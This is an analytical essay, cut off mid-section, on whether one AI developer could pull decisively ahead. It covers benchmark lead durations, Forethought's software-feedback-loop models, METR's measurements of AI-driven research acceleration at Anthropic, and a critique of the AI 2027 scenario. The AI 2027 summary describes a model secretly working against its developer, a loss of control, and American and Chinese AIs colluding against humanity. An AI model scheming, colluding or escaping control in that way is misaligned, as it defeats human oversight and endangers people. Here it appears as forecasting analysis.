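| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

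The median lead is 84 days, and including OpenAI's in-between releases doesn't change it. That is much shorter than the 20-month median for Bostrom's six technology races. Three different companies caught up with a leader, so a leader that held off one pursuer would still have faced the others.

### Turning points into time

A gap in points can also be converted into time. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so

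lead in years = gap in points/15

A two-point gap, like Astra's over Fable 5.1 in September, converts to 0.13 years, or about seven weeks. The conversion assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Counting the days until a rival matches a score is safer because it depends only on the order of the scores and the release dates.

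Converting points to weeks of progress also doesn't predict when the next release will come. Fable 5.2's five-point lead equaled about 17 weeks of progress, but OpenAI caught up in about eight days. OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so OpenAI must have been close to Fable 5.2's level before Fable 5.2 came out.

The lag is longer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In June 2026 the best one in Epoch's data was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 152.7 points. That was 8.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, or about seven months of progress at 15 points a year. The first model of any kind to pass GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, 210 days earlier, which is also about seven months. The lag was shorter in July 2025, when Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 reached a score that the leading models had passed only three or four months before.

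Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI finds a similar lag between Chinese and American models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

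Some of the lag in open-weight models is deliberate. Zvi quotes the Chinese company Moonshot as saying that it could have made its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking. If open-weight models fall further behind, that may partly reflect developers' caution about what they release.

### The odds of another year-long lead

GPT-4's year at the top looks like a freak event next to a median of seven weeks. How much of a freak depends on the curve that the analyst assumes. The simplest is the exponential, under which the leading model has the same chance of losing first place every week, however long it has been there. With a median of seven weeks, the chance that a lead lasts longer than t weeks is

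P(longer than t) = 2^(−t/7)

About one lead in 140 would be expected to last 50 weeks, roughly as long as GPT-4 led, but one of the 18 leads on record lasted that long.

One long lead in 18 is too little evidence to reject or confirm the exponential curve. If the curve is right, the probability of at least one lead that long among 18 is about 12%. The observed rate of 5.6% is eight times the curve's estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 27%.

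A curve with a heavier tail can have the same median. Suppose the chance of a lead longer than t weeks is 1/(1 + t/16.9)². Half of all leads still end within seven weeks, but the leader becomes harder to overtake the longer it stays in front. Under this curve, a lead has a 6.4% chance of lasting more than 50 weeks and a 2.1% chance of lasting more than 100, compared with one in 20,000 for 100 weeks under the exponential curve. The two curves therefore differ by a factor of about 400 on leads long enough that they could be decisive, and short leads provide very little information about which curve is right.

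The exponential curve also assumes that the weekly chance of losing the lead is constant. If AI improves itself, that chance may fall, because a developer that is ahead this month may be harder to catch next month. This is the possibility that worries analysts most, and fitting an exponential curve rules it out before they look at the data.

The result also depends on whether the analyst counts models or companies. In the company record, the lead changed hands four times in 642 days, or once every 160 days on average. Under the same exponential curve, fitted to that rate, a company has an 11% chance of leading for as long as GPT-4 did. That is sixteen times the figure for models, although four handovers are far too few to make the 11% reliable. The company figure is more relevant to claims that one developer will dominate, because those claims are about companies.

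When GPT-4 was released in early 2023, few companies were seriously trying to match it. Many are now, so the 0.7% may be about right for a model released today. But the odds could change again if the industry does, and an intelligence explosion would be a much bigger change than the arrival of a few competitors.

### Models that outsiders can't use

A model normally enters Epoch's record of leads on the day of its release, but developers use their models internally before releasing them. If one developer finishes a model in January, a rival finishes an equally good one in April, and both release in June, the record shows a tie even though the first developer was three months ahead. These delays don't cancel out, because some developers wait longer than others, and a developer that wanted to hide a lead would wait longest.

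In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners were already using it before its public release, as Epoch AI noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that July. Epoch's table lists an early version of the model without a score. OpenAI's recorded lead that spring is therefore only over the models Epoch had scored, and Anthropic may well have had the better system.

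In November, Anthropic still had a newer model internally than the one it had just released. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and Zvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate refers to the internal model. He thinks the two models are reasonably close in ability. METR had also tested an early version of the released model, which was better at AI research than the version the public got. The internal model is the important one for a software feedback loop because it does the research.

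There are some hints that the companies' best systems, including unreleased ones, are close in ability. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long certain computing problems must take to solve. Anthropic posted its own disproof, found with Claude, and dated its finding to October 16. Such close timing would be surprising if one company were a year ahead. But this is only one result, and two systems of quite different ability might both be good enough to find it.

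### Whether leads will stay short

Nearly all the leads in Epoch's record arose while people were doing most of the research, but that is changing. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

If progress became ten times faster and rivals still needed twelve weeks to match the leader, the gap would grow from about 3.5 points to about 35. That is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, which came out more than two years apart. If rivals also caught up ten times faster, in little more than a week, the gap would stay at about 3.5 points.

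*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the index, proposes using such scores to detect a sudden acceleration. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. Even a confirmed acceleration wouldn't show that one developer was pulling ahead of the others.

The best reply to the worry is that rivals have already caught up through changes of method. In late 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI was first, with o1, and the top score started to rise faster. This was a good opportunity for a lasting lead, but Google matched o1 in 98 days, and a revised version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came within a point of it in less than six months. Rivals didn't take noticeably longer to match OpenAI's later models, even as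 the industry moved on to systems that carry out long tasks with software tools.

This is evidence against the idea that any breakthrough gives its inventor a commanding lead. But human researchers could understand and rebuild the reasoning method, and rivals could study o1 because OpenAI sold access to it. They would find it much harder to copy a method that an AI had discovered inside a company that released neither the method nor the model. Developers are also trying to prevent distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and OpenAI strengthened its protections against it with GPT-6.2.

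A leader can also choose to slow down. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model to January 2027. It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help improve their successors. Rivals have typically needed 84 days to match a leading model, so a company that waited 60 to 90 days while its rivals continued would risk losing most or all of its lead.

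## Forethought's probabilities for a software feedback loop

Rivals have typically needed about twelve weeks to match a leading model, but people were still doing most of the research. In two papers from 2025, Forethought asks how fast AI would improve if AI did all of that work. Forethought holds the supply of chips fixed, so any acceleration must come from AI improving its own training methods, model designs and data. If this software feedback loop is strong enough, it produces what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

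Others besides Forethought take the software feedback loop seriously. Many leading AI researchers believe that AI will change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a study based on interviews with 25 researchers, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) trace this belief to the loop.

### Doublings that speed up or slow down

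Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh two effects. Better software lets a company run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, but researchers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The parameter r compares these effects by measuring how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

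Suppose AI does all the research and software has just doubled in efficiency, so the company can run twice as many AI researchers as before. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers are doing it. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r)/2

If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers finish it in 79% of the time. If r is 0.75, it takes 2.52 times as much work, and twice as many researchers need 1.26 times as long. The table shows five doublings for three values of r, assuming the first takes six months.

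| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Third | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| Total | 19.9 | 30.0 | 50.2 |

Software ends up 32 times as efficient in every column. Progress continues but keeps slowing down when r is below 1, and it keeps speeding up when r is above 1. At r = 1.5, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 29 months, which is impossible, so the model has to fail at some point.

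The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that runaway growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Ability can grow towards infinity by some fixed date only if the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the feedback loop once, quickly shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose each new generation of AI takes a month to build, and the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second is three times as capable as the first, and so on. Ability then grows faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date.

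It would also be about 5,000 times higher after six months, so Ord's result is not very reassuring about a decisive lead, because a company doesn't need infinite ability to overwhelm its rivals. The generation time matters more if it is long, because a company that needs six months to train each model completes only two rounds of the loop in a year. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs, as they have in the past.

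### Estimating r

Both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They compared the growth of research effort in several fields of software with the growth in efficiency that followed. For computer vision, their central estimate of the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth was about 1.4, which is high enough for a feedback loop to accelerate. For Stockfish, a chess program, it was only about 0.8, and at that ratio the loop would fade.

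Neither field exactly matches the research that produces today's leading models. Research effort is also hard to measure, because a field can double its number of researchers without doubling the amount of good work. Software research can make AI smarter as well as more efficient, but estimates based on efficiency leave out the gains in intelligence. Including them raises r.

Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. That is a fair reading, since their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. But the estimates come from human research, and r could fall as software improves. An r of 1.4 today would start an acceleration, which would end once r dropped below 1.

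### From r to years of progress

Even if r is above 1, the acceleration might be small or short. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate its size in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), using a Monte Carlo simulation with four main inputs. Their model starts when a company deploys AI that can do all of the company's AI research.

The first input, the initial speed-up, is how much faster software improves as soon as the company deploys this AI, and it ranges from 2 to 32. The second is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The fourth allows for the diminishing returns Davidson and Houlden expect when many researchers work in parallel and duplicate some of one another's work.

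Forethought's researchers conclude that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They think it is somewhat unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into less than one. The remaining chance, about 40%, is that it would compress three years of progress or less into that time. A year of progress here means what better software and more computing power have recently achieved together in a year, so software improvements alone would have to match the gains from both. If the company also adds chips during the explosion, total progress will be greater.

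A simplified version of the model shows how the inputs interact. Suppose software efficiency doubles every eight months at today's pace, and better software and more chips together make AI ten times better each year, measured in the same units. Three years of progress at that combined rate is a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. The table shows how long ten doublings would take from software improvements alone.

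| Initial speed-up | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17.5 months | 40 months | 140 months |
| 8 times | 4.4 months | 10 months | 35 months |
| 32 times | 1.1 months | 2.5 months | 8.7 months |

Whether three years of progress fit into less than one year depends on the initial speed-up as well as on r. They fit with a 32-fold speed-up even if r is 0.75 and the loop is fading, but not with a twofold speed-up, even if r is 1.5. So Forethought's 60% shouldn't be read as the probability that r is above 1.

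Ten years of progress would be a ten-billionfold improvement, or about 33 doublings. At r = 1.5 and an initial speed-up of 8, these would take less than five months, only slightly longer than the first ten doublings. The main obstacle is that software may hit a limit before it improves that much.

That limit is the input with the weakest evidence. Davidson asked various people how AI software might become more efficient than the human brain and how big they guessed the gains would be, and he calls the resulting estimates especially speculative. He has also accepted the criticism that the simulation uses too narrow a range for the limit. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely, and would presumably also make some of the simulated explosions end sooner.

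The initial speed-up is also a judgement, because no company has yet handed all of its research over to AI. Of the three inputs, only r has been measured much, and those measurements come from other kinds of software. The 60% is also conditional on a company having already fully automated its AI research. If there is a 50% chance of that by some date, there is a 30% chance that the compressed three years of progress will begin by then.

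### The shortage of chips

The main objection to this scenario is that AI research needs chips as well as ideas. Many ideas for improving AI fail, and companies run experiments to find out which ones work. If a company gained a million AI systems doing research but no new chips, those systems might have to wait a long time to run their experiments.

Economists describe this kind of problem with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, then

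research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose AI increases research labour tenfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 0.5, output rises 1.8-fold, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, so output rises 3.2-fold, and adding more labour can keep raising it without limit. If σ is 2.58, output rises 4.6-fold.

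That last value comes from Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who used a decade of data on four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computing power fairly easily. In a second model, they assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest AI models, which take more computing power as the models grow. This gave a σ of about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra chips. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers need experiments that large.

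A defender of the software loop can reply that this second assumption fits the past better than the scenario. Models grew because companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, the largest training run would stay about the same size, so experiments near that size wouldn't keep needing more compute.

The shortage of chips also affects the estimate of r. Suppose that in the past researchers and computing power both doubled, and software efficiency then doubled 1.4 times. If researchers account for only half of this gain, extra researchers alone give an r of 0.7, and the loop fades. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs cheaper. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many useful experiments on its existing chips, it has effectively doubled both inputs, and r is 1.4 again. If only some experiments become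 cheaper, r lies somewhere between 0.7 and 1.4, and it isn't obvious whether it exceeds 1.

A slower explosion is possible even if software alone can't sustain one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also model research in other parts of the economy and let higher output fund further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Rivals would have much more time to react over six years than over six months.

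### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Forethought had to guess how much AI would speed up research, partly because outsiders had little information from inside the companies. METR obtained some between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

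METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

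The 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's overall pace to its earlier pace, whatever the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 and base new forecasts on it.

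The confidence interval omits some sources of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast, and that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI similarly found that the measures showing acceleration across the industry were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies have deliberately trained their models to do better. Choices about which research project to pursue are much harder to check, and progress there may have been slower.

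Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't examine it. The 80% is therefore an expert guess that readers have to take largely on trust. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. But the 1.9 has some support from outside METR, because Anthropic had itself reported about 1.7 before METR included Anthropic's newest internal models, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

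### How much faster the researchers work

A twofold increase in progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to make up the whole difference. When software supplies a share s of normal progress, its own rate must rise by a factor of

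1 + 1/s

to double progress overall. That is 3 if software supplies half of normal progress and 2.5 if it supplies two thirds. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.

She then assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally for software research and that σ is 1. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4- to 9-fold. Months of faster progress would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to perhaps 10. Each researcher would then have to do ten days' work in a day.

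In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a similar figure, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is less impressive than it looks, because she could easily have answered 5 or 20.

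Other measurements of productivity are lower. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) inferred from this figure that researchers had become more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagreed. A survey of AI users by METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

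Anthropic's conversion from productivity to progress was also much more pessimistic than Cotra's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company as estimating that doubling progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it then observed. If that gain was fourfold, doubling progress would require about a fortyfold gain. A few months later, staff reported a twelvefold gain, and METR found that progress had nearly doubled. Anthropic's conversion may have been too pessimistic, something besides staff productivity may have contributed more than METR thinks, or the benchmarks may exaggerate the progress.

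METR's result also bears on the chip shortage objection. If σ were 0.5 and labour and computing power mattered equally, even unlimited labour could at most double the speed of software progress, so Cotra's factor of 2.5 to 3 would be impossible. If METR and Cotra are right, that strict version of the objection is wrong. A weaker version remains possible, because with σ at 0.8, AI could triple research output but not raise it above 16 times today's level. A company could see a strong acceleration for a year or two and then reach that limit.

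METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

An AI company can double its pace even if r is not above 1. Better tools might make human researchers more productive once, with progress slowing again as the easy improvements run out. In the simplified model, a company with an initial speed-up of 8 and an r of 0.75 still progresses several times faster than today for months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

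METR's report describes people using AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Forethought's loop starts later, when AI does all the research, so the measured 1.9 isn't an estimate of r. It also isn't an estimate of the initial speed-up, which assumes fully automated research and covers only software. But if AI assistants have already made software progress two to three times as fast, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, a twofold speed-up from full automation, looks too low.

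The best sign of a self-sustaining loop would be a speed-up that keeps growing even though the company adds people and chips no faster than before. Cotra points out that even staying at twice the old pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing, because ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows at about its old rate. Progress that stayed at twice the old pace would therefore be consistent with feedback that just offsets the growing difficulty, while a rise from two to three to five times the old pace would be much stronger evidence of an explosion.

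Anthropic's safety policy sets the company's own threshold for this kind of acceleration at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

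In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. It also criticised the company for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before AI could do all of that research itself. By November, METR thought such an acceleration was probably under way, which is a large change since the spring.

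### From fast progress to one company's lead

Forethought's 60% and 20% estimates apply to the first step of the three-step chain, not to whether one company stays ahead. To estimate the second step, an analyst also has to consider when rivals will automate their own research, how many chips they have, and how much they can learn or steal from the leader.

The simplified model shows how much the timing matters. If r = 1.5 and the initial speed-up is 8, the leader completes ten doublings in 4.4 months. When a rival with the same number of chips starts the usual 84 days later, the leader's software is already about 12 times as efficient as the rival's. By the time the leader finishes its tenth doubling, its software is about 300 times as efficient. If software has then reached its limit, the rival catches up completely 84 days later.

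A company that starts later can still finish first if it has enough chips. If computing power simply multiplies the number of AI researchers and the experiments they can run, a rival with twice as many chips as the leader goes through the whole process in half the time, but still finishes about two and a half weeks after the leader. With three times as many chips, it finishes first. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because research teams get less efficient as they grow, but a company that is ahead in software and behind in chips could still lose its lead.

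Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots produce more chips. The software loop most favours a single company, because the company can run it in data centres it already has. The other two depend on chip designers, factories and equipment makers, many of them in other countries, and any of these could supply a rival or refuse to supply the leader.

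A rival that steals the leader's latest model doesn't have to repeat the research. In the example, a theft just before the leader's tenth doubling would immediately close most of the 300-fold gap. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that surpasses human researchers, and maybe the model itself. A stolen model loses its value quickly if the leader is still doubling every few weeks, so the thief would have to keep stealing or have enough chips to continue the research alone.

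A rival could also still learn a lot by hiring one of Anthropic's researchers, because they understand how the work is done. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, secrecy is protecting some of Anthropic's lead, at least until others find the same methods.

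There is a little evidence on whether Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The comparison also includes Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not its rivals'. OpenAI's quick response to Fable 5.2 that November is also evidence against a large gap.

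## AI 2027: a detailed story about one leading company

Forethought estimates how fast AI could improve, but a company's lead also depends on what its rivals, foreign spies and its own government do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines all of these in one story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The AI Futures Project, a research group directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it that April.

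### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game in which players take the parts of companies and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

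AI 2027 has two endings and recommends neither. In the ending finished first, AI kills nearly everyone. The more hopeful ending, added later, branches off in October 2027.

For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI does so much of the research that the trends themselves start to change, and the scenario relies on guesses about how much. Within that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this pace roughly their median guess, but they find it plausible that the change could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between ten weeks and five years.

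In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario of the years up to 2026, which anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. He also got many things wrong, and one fairly successful scenario is weak evidence that a second, much more ambitious one will be accurate.

### OpenBrain's lead, step by step

In late 2025 OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain develops AI mainly to help with AI research, and AI 2027 tracks the effect with a multiplier. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Algorithms account for only about half of normal progress, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast. The table compares OpenBrain with DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story.

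| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 1.5 | Six months behind |
| February 2027 | 3 | Steals OpenBrain's best model |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | Two months behind |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | 20 or more | Level |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | 200 | Slightly behind, with a multiplier of 150 |

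Secrecy widens the lead over other American companies. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its software research, and it keeps the model for its own use. Its American rivals don't release anything close to OpenBrain's January system until July. They ask for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but by then the company has the President's support.

In February 2027, Chinese agents narrow OpenBrain's lead by stealing Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They copy 25 fragments from 25 servers in under two hours. The US President responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage. The theft brings DeepCent level only briefly, because it has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, which builds a better model the following month. By August, DeepCent has also lost its last spy inside OpenBrain.

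Between mid-2026 and August 2027, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks from six months to two, but the difference in ability grows because AI increasingly speeds up software research. When AI multiplies the pace of that research by 1.5, a six-month lead equals nine months of progress at the ordinary pace. During the summer of 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead equals 20 to 50 months. This conversion assumes that ordinary research would have kept up its pace for that long, and AI 2027 expects easy improvements to run out eventually.

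In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. After a whistleblower tells the press, the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain's managers to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The main argument for carrying on is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months, and China offers large concessions for a mutual pause, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. But OpenBrain is already losing control of its AI, and the American and Chinese AIs later make a deal with each other at humanity's expense.

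In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer but weaker model, and DeepCent starts to catch up. To protect the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five leading American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again. By 2030, countries are joining a world government that the United States obviously controls.

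OpenBrain doesn't dominate the world as an independent company in either ending of AI 2027. In the first, AI defeats everyone, and in the second, a committee of executives and officials controls a merged American project. Before the merger, the other American companies together have two and a half times as much computing power as OpenBrain. The government's decision about which company to back may therefore matter as much as OpenBrain's technical lead.

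### Why the most likely story is still unlikely

Suppose AI has to pass through four stages, and each takes three months with probability 0.5, six months with probability 0.3 and twelve months with probability 0.2, independently of the others. An author who always writes down the likeliest next step gives every stage three months, and the story lasts a year. No other single path is as likely, but its probability is only

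0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The four stages have a 94% chance of taking longer than they do in the story. The median total is 21 months, and the most likely total is 24 months, because many paths add up to two years and only one adds up to one year. A story built from likely steps can therefore be too fast as well as improbable.

But the broader claim could still be likely even though the exact path is improbable. In the same example, AI has a 69% chance of completing all four stages within two years. The probability of a single winner is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to one, including many that look nothing like OpenBrain's.

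On November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 clarifying that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly what people can do, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the rest to later years. Her modal year is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't happen that year, and her median is 2030.

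### The quarrel over the timelines model

Several supporting forecasts accompany the story. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the programming work of the company's best engineer 30 times faster. One of its methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the hardest tasks that AI can complete. METR had found that the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and about every four months after that.

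In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. In one version of it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into

5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

titotal objected that this assumption does most of the work and that today's abilities hardly affect the result. For example, an AI with a one-hour horizon needs 11 doublings to handle tasks that take a person a year of work, and it gets there in 34 months. An AI with a one-minute horizon needs 17 doublings but gets there in 42 months. Making today's AI sixty times worse delays the forecast by less than eight months, compared with 30 months if every doubling takes five months. titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

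The AI Futures Project has conceded much of this. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges the error in the graph. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), Eli Lifland, one of the story's authors, recalls that his own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, although the model gave December 2028. He had moved it later to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and he is glad he did. The update also lists disagreement over whether the trend accelerates as a huge weakness of the time-horizon method.

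FutureSearch (2025), one of the groups that worked on the original forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the original model. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Even if AI does automate coding in 2027 or 2028, the original model won't deserve much credit for predicting it.

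### The pull of detail

People often judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the early 1980s, one group of forecasting experts estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would suspend diplomatic relations. They gave a higher probability than a second group gave for the suspension alone. The suspension is easier to imagine when the invasion provides a reason for it.

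*AI 2027* gives a reason for almost everything that happens in it. A reader who would normally doubt that China could steal an American company's best model may find the theft plausible after reading how the spies split up the file.

The authors know that their details are unlikely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland puts the chance that AI would develop the particular kind of goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%, and says any other specific guess would also be unlikely. The authors say that the detail led them to notice questions they had missed, and that it lets others check later who was right. Those are good reasons for writing a scenario, but they don't make readers less prone to the fallacy. The clarification about the modal year came more than seven months after publication, when many people had presumably already taken the title as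 a prediction.

### One leader as a premise

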